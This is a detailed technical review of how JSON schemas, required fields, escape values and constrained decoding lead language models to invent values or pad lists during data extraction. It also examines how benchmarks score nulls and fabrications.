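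Scoring can also penalize abstention. The paper's sample schema asks for the nationalities of two film directors, and every field is required and cannot be null. A null for one director would break the schema and give the whole record a score of zero, while a wrong nationality would lose credit only for that value. A model that is unsure therefore scores better by guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

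*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) excludes absent fields by design. GPT-4o first generated complete records, such as requests for sick leave or an equipment loan, and then wrote an email containing each record's details. The researchers checked the emails by hand and kept 995 that contained all the required information. A null in a model's output is therefore always an omission, and the benchmark does not measure how often models invent values for missing fields.

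The two best models, GPT-4o and Gemma3 27B, each had an F1 of 0.96 on individual fields but only 0.52 on a measure based on completely correct records. When a record has five to ten fields, a small error rate per field is enough to make about half of the records incorrect. Of GPT-4o's 473 faulty records, 96.4% contained a wrong value and 9.3% were missing a value.

Tenckhoff and colleagues also compared five ways of prompting the models, using a points system:

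- a perfect record earns 10 points;
- each wrong or extra value costs 1 point;
- each missing value or field costs 2 points;
- an output with no usable record costs 15 points.

A wrong guess therefore loses half as many points as a null. These penalties conflict with their argument elsewhere in the paper that a wrong value "can silently corrupt downstream logic" and that a missing field is often less serious. Favoring guesses does little harm when the source contains every answer. But a developer who used the points to choose a prompt for real invoices might pick one that fills fields that should be empty.

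The comparison also gives evidence on whether enforcing a schema improves the values. With the schema only in the prompt, the models omitted 2,879 values or fields in total and returned 14,171 wrong or extra ones. When the software also enforced the schema, omissions fell to 1,169 and wrong or extra values rose to 20,652. Part of that rise could come from outputs that were unusable without enforcement, since the number of unusable outputs fell from 1,597 to 18. But DeepSeek-R1 14B had only one unusable output without enforcement, and its count of perfect records still fell from 433 to 364.

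Other tests don't show such clear harm from enforcing the schema, but they don't show that it reliably improves the values either. When Singh and colleagues enforced the schema for three models on the meeting records, Value Accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. With a complex schema, enforcement may not produce a record at all. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their test with the providers' own enforcement features, valid outputs fell from 107 to 77, partly because every provider rejected the schema for résumés.

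### Completeness

Some evaluators have no gold answers, so they measure completeness, which in its simplest form is the share of fields that are not null. In the 1,000-field example, System A's completeness is 55% and System B's is 100%. A system that correctly returned all 600 values and left the 400 absent fields null would score 60%. The measure therefore ranks System B, which fills every absent field, above a system that makes no mistakes.

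Kazemi, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction*, tried to improve on this. They put 29 questions about environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters to 300 European sustainability reports. Software cut each report into passages and gave the model, Qwen3-8B, those that seemed most relevant to the question. The researchers compared 16 configurations, which differed in the length and number of the passages. Writing gold answers for the full collection of 14,389 reports would have taken months, so they defined four layers of completeness that need none:

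- **Layer 1** is the share of questions that received a usable answer. It treats refusals such as "not disclosed" as nulls, along with software errors and answers in the wrong form, such as a reply without a digit to a question that asks for a number.
- **Layer 2** is the share of fields filled within structured answers, so a record with eight of its ten fields filled scores higher than one with a single field filled.
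- **Layer 3** tries to set absent fields aside. It treats a figure as disclosed if at least half of the 16 configurations returned an answer, and then measures how many of those figures each configuration answered.
- **Layer 4** sorts the nulls by cause, for instance a refusal, an empty answer or an answer in the wrong form.

Layer 1 completeness rose from 48.7% to 73.2%, and Layer 3 completeness from 68.4% to 95.2%, between the setting with the fewest and shortest passages and the one with the most and longest. For facts that nearly every report contains, such as the company's legal name, a null is usually an omission, so completeness reasonably approximates the share of values that the system found. It is much less useful for rare disclosures, such as places with a risk of child labour, where most nulls are probably correct.

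No layer compares a value with the report, and Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that a confident wrong answer counts as complete. Layer 3 also relies on agreement between configurations that all use the same model. If that model tends to guess a figure that the report omits, most configurations will return a value and the figure will count as disclosed. Sixteen copies of System B would all fill all 1,000 fields, so each would score 100%.

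The researchers then had three other models check 45 cases against passages from the original reports. They accepted a verdict only if at least two of the models agreed and supported it with genuine quotations. Fifteen cases were figures that Layer 3 had classed as disclosed. The judges reached a verdict on 12 of them and found that eight were not disclosed. The other 30 were answers from the configuration that the paper recommends, which scored 94.6% on Layer 3. The judges reached a verdict on 25 of these: six were correct, three partly correct, ten incorrect and six impossible to verify.

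This sample is too small to give an error rate for the whole study. The judges also saw at most 12 passages for each case, so they may have missed figures elsewhere in a report. But even this rough check found many wrong answers in a configuration with nearly complete output.

### Zero, false and "not recorded"

Layers 1 and 2 count any number as an answer, including zero. One ESG question concerns the number of violations of indigenous people's rights. A company that reports zero violations has made a claim that others can check, unlike a company that doesn't mention the subject. If a model writes 0 for both, it scores perfectly on completeness, and the database shows zero violations for both companies.

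Zhang and colleagues distinguish zero from null in number fields. One of their documents, a Texas oil and gas form, has a 0 on the line for oil to credit back to leases. The gold answer is 0, so a null would be an error. If the line were blank, the gold answer would be null and a 0 would be an error.

The scorer is more lenient with certain checkbox fields on scanned forms, accepting either false or null when a box is blank. This is reasonable because nobody can tell from an empty box whether the person meant "no" or skipped the question. The labelling rules use false even if the box doesn't appear on that copy of the form, and null only when the whole page is absent from the filing. Users who need to separate "no" from "not asked" can't tell from the score whether a system does so.

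### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key can be wrong about which fields should be empty. For ordinary business documents, Zhang and colleagues ran several extraction systems and provisionally accepted any answer on which all of them agreed, including null. Human annotators settled the disputes that the software could not resolve. If every system overlooks a value, the key will contain null, and a better system that finds the value will appear to have hallucinated it. A guess that every system makes can also become the gold answer. Shared guesses are most likely for predictable values, such as the usual currency, where a reliable null is most important for testing.

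Zhang's team reduced the risk by using systems from different model families, since related systems share mistakes. Two other groups of documents carry almost none of this risk. People checked every field on 169 scanned forms, and the researchers chose the values for the synthetic lists before creating the documents.

Singh and colleagues had people write the answer key with help from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the models tested. They then checked five random samples of 100 Wikipedia records and estimated that about 3% of records still contained an error, or roughly 150 of the 5,000. They corrected the errors they found, but the top three models on these records are within half a percentage point of one another, so the remaining errors could change their order.

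Wrong nulls matter most when a system rarely fabricates. Suppose 12 of the 400 nulls in the 1,000-field key are wrong, and a careful system returns the correct value for all 12. It also fills 10 fields whose values are truly absent. Its measured fabrication rate is 22/400, or 5.5%, but its true rate is 10/388, or 2.6%. More than half of its apparent fabrications are correct readings, which an evaluator can find only by checking all 22 against the document.

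## Does a required field make a model invent a value?

A required field with no escape value can make a model invent an answer it would not have given in prose. How often this happens depends on the model. The main evidence is PhantomFill, Usman's benchmark of questions whose answers are not in the input. GPT-5.5 invented an answer in 2% of trials when it replied in prose, and in every trial when it had to fill required JSON fields. Most of the other models invented answers in prose too, so the schema explains much less of their behavior.

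### How constrained decoding blocks a refusal

Suppose a model has read the Leeds invoice and is about to write "The invoice does not give a payment method." Constrained decoding rules this out in several steps:

1. A JSON record must start with an opening brace. The refusal starts with "The", which is illegal there.
2. After the brace, the only legal text is the name of a field in the schema.
3. The closing brace stays illegal until every required field is present, so the model cannot stop early or skip `payment_method`.
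4. At `payment_method`, the only legal tokens are those that continue `bank_transfer`, `card` or `cash`.
5. The schema allows no extra fields, so the model has nowhere to add that the payment method is a guess.

OpenAI and Anthropic both let a model break the schema to refuse an unsafe request, and they flag the refusal so that the developer's program can detect it. This exception doesn't cover a missing payment method, which is not a safety problem. Anthropic also doesn't apply the schema to the model's thinking, so a model could identify the payment method as missing from the invoice and still have to choose one in its output.

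The size of the distortion depends on Z, the total probability of the legal tokens. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a study of when models should decline to call a software tool, credits this result to Reddy and colleagues. Since q(v)/p(v) = 1/Z for every legal token, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)) = log(1/Z).

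If every token the model might choose is legal, Z is 1 and the divergence is zero. In the earlier `payment_method` example, Z is 0.30 and the divergence is 1.2. If a model has a 98% probability of starting a refusal, Z is 0.02 and the divergence is 3.9. The constraint therefore distorts the output most when the model is most likely to report that there is no answer.

Masking one token at a time causes a further distortion, because a token can be legal even when the rest of what the model would have written is not. Suppose a sentiment field allows only "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "mixed", and a model that writes one letter at a time would otherwise write "not available". The letter "n" is legal because two permitted values start with it, but the next letter, "o", is illegal, so the model has to continue with "negative" or "neutral".

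Grammar-aligned decoding tries to correct this. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define its target as the model's own distribution over whole outputs, restricted to those that fit the grammar:

p_GAD(x) ∝ p(x) · 1[x fits the grammar].

With invented probabilities for the sentiment field, the methods compare as follows:

| | not available | mixed | negative | neutral |
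|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 70% | 20% | 6% | 4% |
| Masking letter by letter | 0% | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| Grammar-aligned decoding | 0% | 67% | 20% | 13% |

Grammar-aligned decoding restores the model's preference for "mixed" over the other values the schema allows, but only changing the schema can make "not available" a possible output.

### What the vendors' documentation says

OpenAI requires every field to appear, although a field may hold null. Its guide warns that the model always tries to follow the schema, which can lead to hallucinations if the input is "completely unrelated to the schema". For such inputs, the guide suggests a prompt that tells the model to return empty parameters or a fixed sentence. The warning would cover a recipe processed with an invoice schema. It less clearly covers the Leeds invoice, which fits the schema and lacks only two values.

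According to Google Cloud's *Structured output*, fields are optional by default, and marking one as required forces the model to provide a value. If the prompt lacks the necessary context, the model relies mainly on its training data. Google Cloud recommends nullable fields to reduce hallucinations, but gives no measurements. In its example, a weather report omits Wednesday's wind speed, and the sample output contains null for that value.

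Anthropic allows at most 24 optional fields per request and at most 16 fields that combine types, including nullable fields written as `["string", "null"]`. For schemas that are too complex, it advises developers to make fields required where possible. The model can fill a required field if there is always a reasonable default. That works for a search tool's settings, but a default due date on an invoice would be a fabricated value. Developers can instead add `"not_stated"` to an enum of strings, which does not combine types and so does not count toward the limit of 16.

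Individual reports of invented values can be hard to interpret. In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer sent GPT-5.2 an invoice schema with empty input and an instruction to leave all fields at their default values if it could not extract anything. The model returned made-up values instead. The developer then ran the same test through the API and could not reproduce the problem.

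### The PhantomFill experiment

Usman tested thirteen models on inputs with the evidence deliberately left out. The first set was 40 social-media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and the models had to describe how people were reacting. The second set was the 20 support tickets described earlier, whose calls nobody had transcribed. Any specific claim about the replies or the customer's words was therefore a fabrication.

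The input and the question stayed the same while the answer format changed:

- **Prose.** The model answered in two to four sentences.
- **JSON with escape values.** Every field accepted either `insufficient_evidence` or null.
- **JSON with required fields.** For the posts, the model had to choose a sentiment from a closed list, fill a list with a minimum number of items and give a representative quote. None of these fields had an escape value.

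Usman put the schema in the prompt but did not enforce it with constrained decoding in the main experiment, so a model could break the format and refuse in prose.

The paper proposes two main measures. The Coerced Fabrication Rate is the share of outputs in the required-field format that give concrete values for unanswerable fields. The Escape Utilization Rate is one minus the fabrication rate in the format with escape values. A third measure counts outputs that break the schema.

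The table shows how often each model fabricated an answer about the posts, ordered from the lowest rate in prose to the highest. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except Opus's two JSON figures, which come from 53 each.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
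| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With required fields, GPT-5.5 reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies that it had never seen.

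Haiku scored 0% because it broke the format in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it could not fill the fields. Opus did the same in 39 of 53. Usman calls the problem with such refusals the "refusal tax", because a program that expects JSON would treat them as a crash. A refusal would do more harm on an ordinary document. If a model refused to fill in the Leeds invoice because two values were missing, the accounts department would also lose the invoice number, the total and the currency.

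### How much does the schema explain?

Usman attributes any change between formats to the format. This is convincing for GPT-5.5, whose fabrication rate had a 95% confidence interval of 0–13% in prose and 91–100% with required fields. It fabricated nothing when the schema had escape values, so it could evidently detect that the replies were missing and report this in JSON.

The same argument is much weaker for the nine open-weight models. They fabricated in 91% of prose trials on average, and three of them did so in every prose trial, so required fields could raise the average by at most nine points. The test therefore can't show whether a required field would make these models fabricate answers to questions they would otherwise leave unanswered.

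The middle column helps to separate two possible effects, the request for JSON and the lack of an escape value. Gemma 4 e4B went from 65% in prose to 92% in JSON with escape values, so most of its increase came while it could still abstain. Mistral's entire increase came between those same two conditions. Gemma 4 26B's rate instead fell from 88% in prose to 60% in JSON with escape values, then rose to 100% without them. Under Usman's own measure, Gemma 4 26B therefore used the escape option in 40% of trials, although the abstract says that all nine open-weight models "ignore" it.

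The prose and JSON outputs were also scored differently. Code scored the JSON, but a language model judged the prose. A second judge agreed with the first 93% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. That kappa implies they would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance, because most verdicts were the same. Scoring errors could not plausibly explain GPT-5.5's 98-point jump, but they might explain a small difference such as Llama 3.1's move from 95% to 100%.

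Usman's last format removed the escape values and imposed a minimum list length. The results apply to that combination, not to required fields in general, because a required field can still accept null.

### Results with constrained decoding

Usman then used constrained decoding to repeat the test on the posts with five open-weight models: Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 14B. Without escape values, they fabricated in 98–100% of trials. This result was almost guaranteed because the sentiment field accepted only concrete answers and every finished record had to contain one. Under the same constraint, Haiku would also have had to choose a sentiment, because it could no longer refuse in prose.

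The more informative run allowed escape values, and all five models still fabricated in 100% of trials. Usman counts 203 usable trials, of which the five models account for 200. Three fields determined whether an output counted as a fabrication: sentiment, main themes and the representative reaction. No model used an escape value for any of these fields in any trial. For a fourth field, the level of controversy, Qwen2.5 used an escape value nine times and Llama 3.1 three times.

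The escape value was therefore available, and at least two of the models could produce it. Usman concludes that the models were "declining to let the option do work", because they used it only where they lost nothing by doing so. But we can't infer a motive from the counts, which could have other explanations. In the typical output that Usman describes, the controversy field comes after the others, so a model's invented answers are already in its context when it fills that field. A post might also suggest a sentiment more strongly than a level of disagreement. Shuffling the order of the fields would test the first explanation.

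These five models had all fabricated values in at least 82% of prose trials. Usman ran GPT-5.5 without constrained decoding, so no software prevented it from refusing, and its jump from 2% to 100% shows the effect of a schema in the prompt.

### When the prompt forbids guessing

In another test, Usman added a system instruction not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no reaction data. This instruction had cut fabrication from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the prose task. With required fields, it made no difference for GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it returned null in every field, and Opus continued to avoid fabrication.

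Each model had only ten trials, so even if a model fabricates in all ten, the 95% interval for its true rate extends down to 72%. The instruction and the schema also conflicted, since no answer could satisfy both. The result shows which one the models usually followed, but not whether an instruction helps when the schema has an escape value.

Instructions worked much better in *PEN-STACK* (2026), which describes software tools for AI agents that design genetic changes. The researchers asked models without those tools to plan 40 projects. Each plan had six fields, such as a safety score, whose values only the tools could compute. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 237 of the 240 values with a "naive" prompt and none with a "coached" prompt. Coaching also reduced the number of invented values from 240 to 0 for NVIDIA's Nemotron and from 233 to 5 for the small Qwen2.5 1.5B.

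Haiku fabricated almost everything in one test and nothing in PhantomFill's required fields. The tests used different subjects and prompts, so the comparison can't identify the cause. It suggests that a model's fabrication rate on one schema is a poor guide to its rate on another.

### Enums and free-text strings

The support tickets show which fields GPT-5.5 invented. It fabricated in none of the prose trials, none of the trials with escape values and all 20 of those with required fields. Within those 20 records, it invented:

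- the customer's sentiment, an enum, 20 times;
- the main complaints, a list, 3 times;
- a quote from the customer, a free-text string, 0 times.

GPT-5.5 wrote "no quote available" in the string field, but the enum field did not allow a disclaimer like this. Usman concludes that fabrication is concentrated in fields that leave no room for a disclaimer. The abstract's claim that GPT-5.5 "quotes customers it never heard" does not match this result.

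For these counts, the Coerced Fabrication Rate is 100% because every record contained at least one invented value. But the model invented values for only 23 of the 60 absent fields, a per-field fabrication rate of 38%.

Field type may not fully explain the contrast. A model can easily guess sentiment from a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts, whereas a quote requires exact words. A fairer comparison would ask for sentiment as both an enum and a free-text string. String fields also did not stop the open-weight models from inventing values. In the constrained runs with escape values, the quote field accepted null, but none of the five models ever returned it.

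All three Claude models had a 0% fabrication rate on the tickets in every format. With required fields, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose in all 20 trials. Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of `insufficient_data` and a reason. A program would still need code to handle that record, but it could at least read the explanation.

Sonnet fabricated public reactions in 90% of trials with required fields but never invented a customer quote. Usman suggests that Sonnet may have been trained to treat a made-up quote from an individual as more harmful than a made-up summary of public reaction. Usman acknowledges that the difference could also arise because a request for a verbatim quote makes the missing evidence unusually obvious.

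### How far the results apply

PhantomFill has one author and covers two subjects, in English. Its inputs are synthetic, so the evidence is certain to be missing. The 40 posts come from templates, so they may be more alike than 40 unrelated documents, and the confidence intervals don't account for that. All the fields that affect the score are unanswerable, whereas on an invoice most fields have values and a model has to identify the few that don't.

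Usman accessed the commercial models through the vendors' command-line tools, which may add their own system prompts. Usman says such prompts would make the effect look smaller, but gives no evidence. A hidden instruction to return machine-readable output could just as easily make the effect look larger.

Newer models may behave differently. Usman did not test GPT-5.6, which OpenAI's guide now recommends for new projects, or Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's documentation now lists. The results for the older Claude models vary too much to support a prediction, but Usman has released the test generator and scoring code, so others can run the same experiment on newer models.

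### Format and accuracy

Other researchers have asked whether structured output makes models less accurate. Their tests use questions that have answers, so a lower score doesn't show that a model fills in fields whose values are missing from the source.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that format restrictions could harm reasoning but improve classification. Lee and colleagues later separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing. In the six open-weight models, the request alone lowered reasoning accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models lost little or no accuracy from the request.

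PhantomFill's result for GPT-5.5 has a similar implication. A schema in the prompt was enough to change the model's behavior, so turning off constrained decoding may not solve either problem.

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that the loss of accuracy depends on how close a model is to its limits. On hard mathematics problems, a long JSON template reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because its answers ran out of space. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy barely changed, from 89.3% to 88.7%. Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku on different mathematics problems with simpler schemas, so the length of the template probably matters too.

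The same two models showed the opposite pattern in PhantomFill, where Haiku never fabricated a reaction in the required fields and Sonnet did so in 90% of trials. A model that stays accurate when it answers in JSON may therefore still invent missing values.

### Fixes and their costs

Usman mainly recommends putting an escape value in every required enum. For GPT-5.5, escape values reduced fabrication from 100% to 0% without breaking the format. Usman also recommends reviewing schemas as carefully as prompts, and measuring an open-weight model's Escape Utilization Rate before relying on the model. That rate should be read alongside the number of format violations, because a refusal in prose breaks the format but still counts as not fabricating.

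A program could flag every required enum in a schema that has no escape value. Usman overstates the benefit in saying that this would have caught "every 100% cell in this paper". Six open-weight models fabricated in 100% of trials even though every field had an escape value, and the program would have passed that schema.

Another option is to have the model answer in prose, then convert the answer to JSON in a second step. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly reduced it in two. It might also help when a value is missing from the source, since GPT-5.5's prose answers were almost always honest. The second step would still need an escape value, or the model would have to turn "there is no reply data" into positive, negative or mixed.

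Escape values can also cause omissions. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" as an option on questions that three models had already answered without it. Accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points on true-or-false questions but changed little on multiple-choice questions. The models chose "Unknown" for many true-or-false questions they had previously answered correctly. Relabeling the true-or-false answers as A, B and C did not remove the problem, so the labels were not the cause.

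In extraction, unnecessary abstention of this kind would lower recall. PhantomFill's ticket results don't show whether it occurs. When the transcript was available, all four commercial models filled every required field correctly, but that schema had no escape value for them to overuse.

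## What happens when a schema asks for more items than the document holds?

A schema can set a minimum length for a list. In JSON Schema the keyword is `minItems`, so this field must hold at least three strings:

```json
"requests": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" }, "minItems": 3 }
```

Developers have a practical reason to set a minimum number of items, since an empty list can break the software that receives it, as dottxt's vendor guide *Bounded arrays* points out. But if the schema requires three requests and the document contains only one, a model can't return three true ones. PhantomFill's schemas included such minimums, but its inputs contained no answers, so a model could pad a list only by inventing entries. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) tested minimums on real documents that often contain some of the requested items, where a model can also pad its list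 with text from the page.

### An email with one request

One of the documents is an email in which Alan asks what percentage of the recipient's time would go on "EGM matters", adds that the accounting group knows the answer will be a guess, and signs off. The email has one true item (n = 1), so if the schema asks for three (k = 3), no true item can fill the other two places. Barali and Paudel call these k − n places forced slots.

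When its prompt set a minimum of three items, Qwen3.5-9B returned the sentence containing the request, the sentence about the accounting group, and "Thanks, Alan". Recall was 100% and precision was 33%. The record was valid JSON, met the minimum and contained only text from the email. A list with just the request would have had 100% recall and 100% precision, but it would have failed validation.

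### The experiment

The 558 documents come from nine sets that people had already annotated. The sets include meeting transcripts, emails, receipts, clinical case reports, product reviews, Wikipedia sentences and passages from novels. Two of the sets are job ads, one annotated for skills and the other for tools and knowledge. Each document contains zero to six of the items in question.

Barali and Paudel cleaned the existing annotations using written rules that settle, for example, how to count a request the sender phrases twice. An AI assistant applied the rules, and one author checked every decision. The cleaned count differs from the original annotators' count in 24% of the documents. Each author also counted the items in 40 documents without seeing the answer lists. One author's counts matched the lists on 35 documents and the other's on 38. People who hadn't written the rules might agree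 less often. But the cleaning hardly affects the main result, a rise in overlong lists of 19.3 percentage points with the original counts and 20.9 with the cleaned counts.

Eight open-weight models, with between 0.8 and 32 billion parameters, ran on a single GPU. Six more, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, ran on hosted services as a separate reference group. Every prompt contained an instruction, a schema and a document, and k was 1, 3 or 5. There were eight conditions:

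- **No count.** The instruction was to list all the items.
- **A count in prose.** The instruction asked for "up to k" or "exactly k" items, in five wordings each.
- **A shown maximum or minimum.** The schema in the prompt contained `maxItems` or `minItems`, but the software did not enforce it.
- **"Fewer is fine".** The prompt with the shown minimum also told the model to list all available items if the document had fewer than k. The line is adapted from a prompt in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 93,695 real extraction requests.
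- **An enforced minimum.** The prompt was the same as for the shown minimum, but constrained decoding blocked shorter lists.
- **An enforced minimum with "N/A".** The model could write "N/A" for missing information.

Before the full run, Barali and Paudel publicly registered their analysis plan and five main comparisons, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. A list over-counts if it has more entries, excluding repeats and placeholders such as "N/A", than the document has true items.

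The table pools results from the eight GPU models at k = 3 and k = 5. The over-counting column covers only documents with fewer than k items, while precision and recall cover all documents.

| Condition | Lists that over-count | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No count | 34.5% | 39% | 83% |
| "Up to k" in prose | 42.7% | 48% | 80% |
| "Exactly k" in prose | 50.9% | 46% | 78% |
| Maximum shown | 35.7% | 43% | 79% |
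| Minimum shown | 55.4% | 35% | 82% |
| Minimum shown, "fewer is fine" | 31.0% | 45% | 76% |
| Minimum enforced | 90.1% | 35% | 91% |
| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 45% | 86% |

### Models treat the minimum as a target

Stating a minimum number of items in the schema raised the share of lists with more items than the document held by about 20 percentage points. The share of lists with exactly the minimum number of entries rose from 5.6% to 35.5%, so many models were stopping at the number in the schema rather than simply writing more. Raising the minimum from 3 to 5 for the same document added another 0.61 entries per list on average.

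Even when the schema gave no count, more than a third of lists were too long, so some over-counting is ordinary extraction error. To exclude that error, Barali and Paudel looked at cases where a model had returned exactly the right number of entries without a count. Showing a minimum made 35.2% of those lists too long, compared with 5.0% for showing a maximum, so a number in the schema isn't enough by itself to cause the padding. The extra entries appear when the minimum, k, exceeds the number of items in the document. When the document already held at least k items, showing the minimum made lists slightly shorter, by 0.15 entries.

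Six of the eight GPU models clearly lengthened their lists, by 0.26 entries (Olmo 3.1 32B) to 1.68 entries (Gemma 4 31B). Results for the two smallest were unclear. Qwen3.5-2B's estimate was positive but very uncertain, and Qwen3.5-0.8B often wrote its answer inside a copy of the schema, which the scoring program treated as an empty list. With the 0.8B model excluded, over-counting rose from 35.0% to 59.8%. All six hosted models also lengthened their lists, DeepSeek V3.2 by as much as 2.39 entries.

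Enforcement raises over-counting to 90.1%, largely because the decoder prevents a shorter list. The entries are free-text strings, so a model could still return the one true request and write "none" in the other slots. Models signalled the shortage without padding in only 4.0% of lists.

Even a minimum of one leads models to invent more entries when the correct answer is an empty list. On the 105 documents with no true item, models returned at least one entry 34.9% of the time with no count, 42.3% with a shown minimum of one, and 82.4% with an enforced one.

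### Does padding find more true items?

Showing the model a minimum item count did not raise recall, although padding might do so if some of the added entries are true items the model would otherwise have missed. Recall was 82%, compared with 83% when no count was shown, and precision fell from 39% to 35%.

The enforced minimum had the highest recall of any condition, at 91%. Barali and Paudel attribute this to the number of entries it adds, an average of 3.2 wrong or surplus entries per list, compared with 2.4 when no count was specified. A model that has to keep writing will sometimes include a correct item it would otherwise have left out.

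Their figures for individual models suggest that most of the gain came instead from making Qwen3.5-0.8B's lists readable. With no count, over half of that model's lists were unreadable on documents with fewer than k items, and enforcement cut that share to below 1%. The share of true items it missed fell from 66.7% to 15.6%. Across the other seven models, average recall rose only from 90.1% to 92.4%, and Ministral 3 14B missed more items under enforcement than without a count. An enforced minimum therefore adds little recall for a model that already writes readable JSON.

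The pooled precision figures also understate the effect of asking for a minimum count. On documents with fewer than k items, the two smallest models produced about 65% of the excess entries even when the schema specified no count, mostly in very long lists. Among the six larger models, the average excess rose from 1.1 entries per list with no count to 1.9 with a shown minimum and 2.9 with an enforced one.

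Asking for "up to k" items gave the best F1, 60% against 53% with no count. But it also produced more lists with too many items, because it affected short and long lists differently.

### Counts in prose

Prompt wording such as "up to three requests" raised over-counting from 34.5% to 42.7%, even though it allows a model to return only one. "Do not include more than k requests" also raised it, to 40.0%, and the most forceful wording, "Extract exactly k requests", raised it to 59.7%. Every wording also shortened the average list, mainly by cutting very long ones. A stated count therefore seems to lengthen short lists and shorten long ones, bringing both closer to k, and an average length can hide the padding. Part of the difference may come from the wording rather than the count, since these prompts replaced "List all".

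Some closed models show the same effect on a different task. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models 123 passages of learner English, along with an error count for each that was either two below or two above the true count. The two GPT and two Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when given the higher number, which was four above the lower one. The two Gemini models changed their counts by about 0.2 or less, though they reported too few errors with every prompt.

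In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one genuine error without being told how many there were. When told there were six, it reported that error and five unsupported ones, including four nonexistent spaces before punctuation. On another passage with four errors, giving Claude Haiku 4.5 a low count reduced the number of errors it reported from 11 to two.

Stating a count in the prompt also affects scoring. In a follow-up on 83 passages, Yang gave the model the true number of errors. An F1 based only on the number of errors rose by 0.22 on average, but a score for the actual corrections rose by only 0.04. An evaluator who puts the expected number of items in the prompt and then checks the number returned is partly measuring whether the model copied it. However, Yang's prompts assert a fact about the text, while a schema minimum sets a condition on the output, so the two may affect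 models differently.

Older models padded lists when asked for more items than existed. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, had models complete lists such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", which have five. The lists typically moved from correct answers to invented ones and then to repetitions. The models still invented items when the number 25 was removed, and nearly all the instruction-tuned models invented more when told to list only facts they were sure of. The models had no document to copy from, so they could pad the lists only by inventing or repeating items.

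### Most of the padding comes from the document

In the extraction experiment, 62.9% of the entries that didn't match a separate true item under a shown minimum were wrong-context values, meaning real text of the wrong kind. Another 29.5% were fabricated, and most of the rest split one true item into two. Under an enforced minimum, the wrong-context share rose to 79.6% and the fabricated share fell to 9.9%.

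The examples show how the models find filler:

- Asked for at least three items from a receipt with one purchase, Qwen3.5-9B added "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL".
- Asked for five skills from a job ad that mentioned one, Olmo 3.1 32B added Java, Python, React JS and Redux, which the rules count as tools.
- Asked for five medications from a case report with three, Ministral invented a contrast agent and a sedative, each marked "(if applicable)".

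A program sorted the entries into these groups. Both authors labelled a sample of 400 entries by hand and confirmed 98% of the program's true-item labels and 85% of its wrong-kind labels, but only 69% of its fabricated labels. Correcting for the program's mistakes lowers the fabricated share under a shown minimum to 23.4%.

A developer might try to remove padding by checking that each entry occurs in the document. Only 0.6% of fabricated entries pass this check. But 46.6% of all extra entries pass it under a shown minimum, and 65.6% under an enforced one, so an entry can occur in the source and still lack grounding. The check also rejects about 19% of the entries that match a true item, partly because the meeting items are summaries rather than quotations.

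### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to remove the schema's minimum item count. Showing the model a maximum instead barely changes over-counting but lowers recall from 83% to 79%. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a maximum of three leaves out at least two items when a document has five.

The line "Fewer is fine" cut over-counting to 31.0%, slightly below the rate with no count, but it also cut recall to 76%. Results vary greatly by model. For Gemma 4 31B, over-counting fell from 62.5% under the plain minimum to 16.0%, and the model missed no more true items than it did with no count. Olmo 3.1 32B also stopped padding most lists, but the share of items it missed rose from 11.5% with no count to 34.6%. Qwen3.5-27B still over-counted on 42.2% of lists, well above its 23.1% with no count. Four hosted models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, also kept listing more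 entries than they did with no count.

Allowing models to enter "N/A" under an enforced minimum reduced over-counting from 90.1% to 51.0%. The two smallest models barely used the option and still padded more than 80% of their lists. Ministral had the lowest padding rate, at 24.3%, but it missed 29.4% of true items, compared with 9.9% under an enforced minimum without the option. Gemma padded 29.9% of its lists and missed only 7.3% of true items, so a low padding rate doesn't have to mean low recall.

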